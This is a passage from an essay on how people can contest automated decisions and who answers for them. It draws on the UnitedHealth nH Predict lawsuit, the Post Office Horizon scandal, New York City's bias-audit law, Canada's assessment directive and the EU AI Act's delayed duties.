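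The plaintiffs' figures don't show that 90% of denials were wrong, as headlines have claimed. On those figures, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, depending on how many of the 99,800 denials that weren't appealed were wrong. The patients who appealed probably had better cases than average, but the figures don't show how much better. Some may also have won by sending documents that the insurer hadn't seen, in which case the denial was wrong about the patient but correct given the data the insurer had.

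Appeals are also rare across Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US health insurance programme for older people. Potter reports that in 2023 its insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve care. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, or roughly 307,000. If even a quarter of the other 2.8 million denials were wrong, about 700,000 people went without care or paid for it themselves as a result.

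Rare appeals also give an insurer little reason to be careful. Suppose it saves $S$ by wrongly denying a claim, a share $a$ of patients appeal, and a share $r$ of them win. If losing an appeal costs the insurer nothing beyond the original claim, it keeps $(1-ar)S$ on average. At 12% and 80%, that is about 90% of the saving, and at 0.2% and 90% it is 99.8%. To make wrongful denials unprofitable, a regulator would have to add a penalty $F$ for each one reversed, where

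$$F > \frac{1-ar}{ar}\,S.$$

The penalty would be about nine times the value of the claim on the Medicare Advantage figures and about 550 times on the plaintiffs' figures. Making appeals easier would be much more practical than imposing penalties that large.

#### What the lawsuit has obtained

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims but let them argue that the company broke its contract, because its plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

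The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, gave the plaintiffs part of the evidence they wanted. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about how the tool works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether it meant the tool to replace physicians' judgement, along with records from its internal AI review board. It doesn't have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, which the court considered irrelevant to the contract claims. The order also cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

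This may be enough to establish whether physicians actually made the decisions. It won't show whether 19 days was a reasonable prediction for Lokken, so the plaintiffs could win without testing the software's accuracy.

The case has also been slow. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that the company got an extra month to produce the documents. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The plaintiffs had objected in August that UnitedHealth was seeking the change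 more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). A trial in December 2027 would begin more than five years after Lokken's injury.

### Appeals against online platforms

Complaining to a social media company takes much less effort. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and larger ones must let users complain for free for at least six months after the decision. Platforms may not use software alone to decide these complaints. According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in roughly two years, and platforms reversed nearly 30% of them.

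That is around 50 million reversals, far more than courts could have handled. As with health insurance, the share is weak evidence about the decisions that nobody challenged. But it does suggest that people will appeal if it takes only a few taps and they can see exactly what they lost.

Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform normally pays the fee, and the body should decide within 90 days, or 180 for very complex disputes. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reported in 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of about 1,500 cases. But many of these were default rulings, which users won because the platform hadn't supplied the post, so they are evidence of platforms failing to cooperate more than of bad moderation.

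The remedy is the weak point here because the bodies' decisions aren't binding, and even a platform that complies may do so too late. A post about a protest is worth much less to its author if it is restored a month afterward.

### When a court presumes that the computer was right

An appeal to a court can fail because English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors once had to show that a computer was reliable before they could use its records, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999.

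The presumption is convenient for simple devices, because without it a prosecutor might need an engineer in every parking case to testify that the clock was accurate. But it worked terribly for Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the person who ran the branch responsible, and between 1999 and 2015 it prosecuted hundreds of branch operators. To rebut the presumption, the defendants needed evidence of faults in Horizon, but they could not get the error records, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

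Lee Castleton had the same difficulty in a civil case over a supposed shortfall of about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer, so he represented himself in the High Court and lost in 2007. The court ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

Exposing the faults in the Post Office's Horizon software took a joint lawsuit by 555 claimants. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The Post Office had by then agreed to pay £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants with only about £12 million, or roughly £21,000 each. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

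In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption. The exercise closed that April without changing the law. A good reform would keep the presumption for simple devices. For complex software, the party relying on it has the records, and would have to disclose known faults and error logs before the other side had to prove anything.

### How laws design the right to contest

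In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that an individual right to contest AI decisions fits the American tradition of due process. They compare forms of this right by whether the law sets precise rules or leaves a flexible standard, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also specifies when the person should win.

The GDPR's right to contest a decision is a procedural standard. Freiesleben and colleagues quote Kaminski and Urban's judgement that the regulation leaves this right "barely articulated". They argue that it could include access to one's data, test queries and information about disagreement among models, but this is their interpretation, not settled law.

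The US law on disputed credit card charges is much more precise. It lists what counts as a billing error, and the card company must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The customer doesn't have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime, so any delay leaves the company waiting for its money. Michigan, by contrast, took Grant Bauserman's tax refund before looking at his protest.

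Precise rules work well when the errors are easy to list, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. They would suit false data in a credit file, but it is much harder to write a rule for deciding when an employer has misjudged an applicant.

#### Colorado and California

Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader AI law from 2024. It lets people correct false data and ask for human review of an adverse decision, but the deployer has to provide that review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. That condition could deny people review where they need it most, because review is expensive when a deployer makes a great many decisions. The attorney general enforces the law, so a person whose request fails can complain but can't sue under it.

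California's privacy regulator generally requires businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions to let people opt out, in areas including lending, housing and employment. Businesses that already use these systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must understand the system's output, consider what the person submits and have the authority to change the decision.

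An opt-out and an appeal help different people. Someone deciding whether to opt out has to guess whether software or a person would treat them better. The benefits program in the earlier example did worse than caseworkers for people with irregular work, so those people should have opted out, but they could have known this only from published error rates for their group. An appeal doesn't require this guess, but people can appeal only after the decision has harmed them.

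The business chooses which to offer, and some exceptions leave people with neither. An employer may refuse both to job applicants if it uses the system only to assess their ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Applicants can't easily check whether an employer meets these conditions. California's rules also cover only systems that replace or nearly replace human decision-making, so whether they apply can depend on whether a recruiter who signs off is really deciding.

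### The people who don't appeal

Even a well-designed appeal takes time. Suppose half of an insurer's refusals of a certain type of $300 claim are wrong, and an appeal takes ten hours of phone calls and forms. Someone who values their time at $20 an hour would spend $200 worth of time to gain $150 on average, so it makes sense to give up. If 10,000 people reason this way, the insurer keeps $1.5 million that it owes, and none of these errors appear in its appeal statistics.

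Challenging a decision is harder for people who are ill, have little money or read the language badly, and benefits and insurance decisions often concern these people. Resources also affect who gets evidence. In Stewart's finished cases, government agencies always had some access to it, while nine of the 32 claimants with private lawyers or no lawyer had none. He counts a case without evidence as a procedural failure, but many of these people lack the resources to go through the procedure at all.

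Michigan reviewed fraud cases that nobody had appealed and reversed most of the findings the computer had made alone. The lack of an appeal therefore didn't mean that people accepted a finding or that it was correct.

A deployer can do the same on a small scale by having staff recheck a random sample of unappealed decisions. If they find 100 mistakes in 400 denials, the true error rate is probably between 21% and 29%. For nH Predict, this would replace guesswork with a usable estimate, and patients would not have to do anything. When the mistakes have a common cause, such as a wrong formula, the deployer can search its records for everyone affected and correct their decisions without waiting for them to complain.

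## Who has to answer for a system

The fourth step of the overlord argument is that nobody visibly answers for automated decision systems. This can still be true when an appeal succeeds, because an insurer can pay one patient's claim without telling anyone why its software rejected the claim or how many other patients' claims it rejected for the same reason.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The definition gives four questions to ask: who has to answer, to whom, what they must explain, and what can happen to them if the explanation is bad.

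A company that publishes a page about its responsible use of AI isn't accountable in this sense, because no forum can question it and nothing happens if the page is wrong. The Robodebt inquiry was a forum that could make ministers and officials explain themselves, but it reported more than three years after the scheme ended.

### How responsibility scatters

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to a result, it is hard to find anyone responsible for it. Take the loan applicant whose credit file contains a stranger's missed payments. Four organisations might have contributed to the refusal:

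| Organisation | What it did | Its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company | Reported that a J. Smith had missed two payments | A J. Smith did miss them |
| Credit bureau | Put them in the wrong J. Smith's file | The names matched |
| Vendor | Built a scorecard that gives fewer points for missed payments | People who miss payments default more often |
| Lender | Refused everyone below 620 points | It treated every applicant alike |

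All four defences are true, but the applicant still has no loan. In a public agency, the official who chose the system may also have moved to another job.

One solution is to make the deployer answer to the affected person for the whole result and let it recover its costs from its suppliers. A shop that sells a faulty kettle has to refund the customer, whoever made it. But a small employer can't examine a vendor's model, so the vendor should also have to answer for faults that only it could have found. The Workday lawsuit is testing whether American discrimination law already allows claims against vendors.

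### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, puts its duties on employers. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check them for race and sex bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

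$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}.$$

Suppose a tool selects 28 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. The first group's ratio is

$$\frac{0.28}{0.40} = 0.70,$$

which is below 0.80, the customary warning level in US employment law. A rejected applicant can't discover this by appealing, because they see one rejection and the ratio depends on all 200 results.

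With only 100 applicants in each group, the gap could also be due to chance. A tool that treated both groups alike and selected 34% of each on average would produce a gap of 12 or more people about 9% of the time.

For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, though the employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of women to men of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43.

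The law doesn't require a tool to reach 0.80 or any other level. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.43 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. The audits also don't cover age or disability, so they couldn't detect the age bias that Derek Mobley alleges against Workday.

#### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

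These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use identical software and only one be covered. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said it didn't. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others should have.

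Employers also have a good reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one, but an audit showing a low ratio could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit that would cost the employer much more. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look better than they are.

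#### What the audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected the 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386, but the two results are closer than they look, because the first is a share of audits and the second a share of ratios, and each audit reports ratios for many groups.

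Missing data is a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the first example also assessed 50 people whose group is unknown. If all 50 belonged to the less selected group and the tool rejected them, that group's selection rate would be 28/150 and its ratio 0.47. If the tool selected all 50, the rate would be 78/150, higher than the other group's. The reported 0.70 is compatible with serious bias against that group or with none. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that for 70% of the ratios they could test this way, the true ratio might be below 0.8. Such extreme cases are unlikely, and the figure drops to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the known ones.

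The law allows test data when an employer has too little of its own, and some auditors used no real applicants, making up the scores with a random number generator. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors often can't access the model, because the vendor has it and the law puts no duties on vendors.

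#### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

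The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources made it rely on complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but refused to investigate why so few people complain or to look for violations without a complaint. That refusal is hard to defend, because rejected applicants usually don't know that a tool assessed them, let alone that the tool should have been audited.

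Enforcement may be improving. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, though the paper is describing the agency's work in general. New York state legislators have also proposed bills that would cover tools even when a person plays the main part in the decision. Under these bills, applicants could sue vendors as well as employers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*.

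Local Law 144 satisfies Bovens's checklist on paper, because employers answer to a city agency, have to publish results and can be fined. In practice, employers could decide that the law did not apply to them, and the agency seldom questioned them.

### Canada's assessments before use

New York's audits can use data from tools that are already rejecting people, but Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires an assessment before a system goes into use. Most federal departments have had to follow the directive since April 2020. The department answers a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and possible effects, and the answers place the system at one of four levels. The levels range from effects on people that are brief and easy to reverse to effects that are permanent. Departments have more duties at higher levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision.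 The department must also publish its assessment.

This would have been useful for Michigan's unemployment agency. A question about what happens to people who don't reply might have exposed the plan to treat silence as fraud. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and a department that wants a system quickly has a reason to choose milder answers.

There is little evidence of compliance. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University listed about 300 automated tools in the Canadian government, when departments had published only 18 assessments. As in New York, outsiders don't know how many assessments there should be, so they can't calculate a compliance rate from these figures. Many of the tools don't make or support decisions about individuals, and the directive originally left out systems from before April 2020.

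The directive is also an internal policy rather than a statute. Departments answer mainly to the Treasury Board, which is part of the same government. The Board can press a department to comply, but it has less reason than a court or an outside regulator to embarrass one.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both vendors and deployers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Vendors must manage risks, check their training data, document how the system works, test its accuracy, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Deployers must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Public bodies and lenders must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using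 it. Most violations of these duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This covers the whole checklist and makes it harder for a vendor and a deployer to blame each other. The check before a product goes on sale is the weak point, because vendors of hiring and credit systems assess their own compliance. Regulators can demand documents later, but they first need a reason to investigate.

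#### The new timetable

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit, benefits and similar uses, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that model to new employers for years without meeting the requirements. Vendors that want to improve their products will eventually lose the exemption, but the rule gives them an incentive to leave old models unchanged.

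Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them. A benefits agency could therefore use an existing high-risk system for almost four more years before these duties apply. A system first used in 2028 would have to comply from the start.

The amending law gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell vendors how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to supervise them. This made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions.

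### The case against heavier duties

The argument about standards is strong for vendors. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a vendor can't easily tell whether 85% is appropriate for a hiring tool. Without a standard, cautious companies may pay for far more testing than they need, while others guess at what is required.

The case for delay is much weaker for deployers, the organizations that use these systems. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to keep logs or to tell applicants that software assessed them. The EU postponed these duties along with the rest, although it could have let them start on time.

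Cost is a more general objection. If an assessment costs €50,000, an employer with 100,000 applicants pays 50 cents per applicant, and one with 500 pays €100. A vendor could do one assessment for all its customers much more cheaply, but people would learn little from it about any one customer, as New York's pooled audits show. The best compromise is probably for vendors to test the model and for deployers to count their own results, since counting mostly requires records they should already have.

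Heavier duties may also push deployers back to human discretion, which is harder to inspect for bias. There is some evidence of this in New York. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers were avoiding the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law.

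One argument against applying duties only to software is that employers can avoid scrutiny by switching it off. The impact ratio works for any method of selection, and US regulators adopted the 0.80 guideline in 1978, long before employers had machine learning. If employers had to publish the ratio however they chose people, they would have less reason to abandon a tool that was fairer than their recruiters.

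Delay also does harm, and to different people. Companies save money while they wait for standards, but existing systems keep making decisions that no outsider has examined. Michigan's software made most of its false fraud findings in under two years, only a little longer than the EU's 16-month postponement. A sensible delay would at least have required deployers to register the systems they already use and keep their records, so regulators could later find and correct old mistakes.

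### What the US federal government has done

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on automated decisions, and the federal government has been trying to limit the states' laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which singled out Colorado's original AI law for requiring companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes the order's plan to challenge state laws in court and restrict them through federal agencies. The order also asked for a proposed federal law that would override conflicting state laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

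The Federal Trade Commission responded in 2026 with a proposed policy statement. In it, the commission argues that companies may be deceiving consumers if they secretly distort an AI's answers for ideological reasons, and that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's "to the extent it conflicts" with the federal rules. The commission took public comments until 31 July.

The argument assumes that a system has a truthful output that a state law could distort. This makes sense for a chatbot asked for a historical date, but less sense for a hiring tool, whose recommendations depend on a threshold that someone chose. Moving that threshold doesn't make a true statement false. The argument hardly applies to Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish a ratio but not to change any output.

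An executive order can't repeal a state law, and a policy statement doesn't settle what federal law overrides. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed each of these federal moves since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. Congress could override those laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would require large developers to address "catastrophic" risks, but a biased hiring tool probably wouldn't count as one. The draft might block state laws that require vendors to build such tools differently while leaving in place those that govern how employers use them.

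Colorado has weakened its AI law. Deployers no longer have to write a detailed risk policy or complete a long impact assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

### Whether anyone answers in practice

The claim that nobody visibly answers for these systems is partly true, but it varies by sector and is least true of public benefits. Courts, parliaments and inquiries have made governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands explain themselves, and those governments have paid compensation. But they answered years after the harm, and taxpayers, including the victims, funded the compensation.

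Lenders in the US and EU can also be held to account, since they have to give reasons for their decisions and regulators can examine them. It is harder to get one of several companies to take responsibility for a mistake. Large platforms answer to regulators in the EU for how they manage their feeds, but much less to anyone in the US.

The claim is nearly true of private hiring. New York has the most direct law, but employers largely decide whether it applies to them. The EU's main duties don't take effect for another year, and no court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. An employer with its applicants' data could check its software for bias in an afternoon by calculating the impact ratio, but in most places nobody can make it publish the result.
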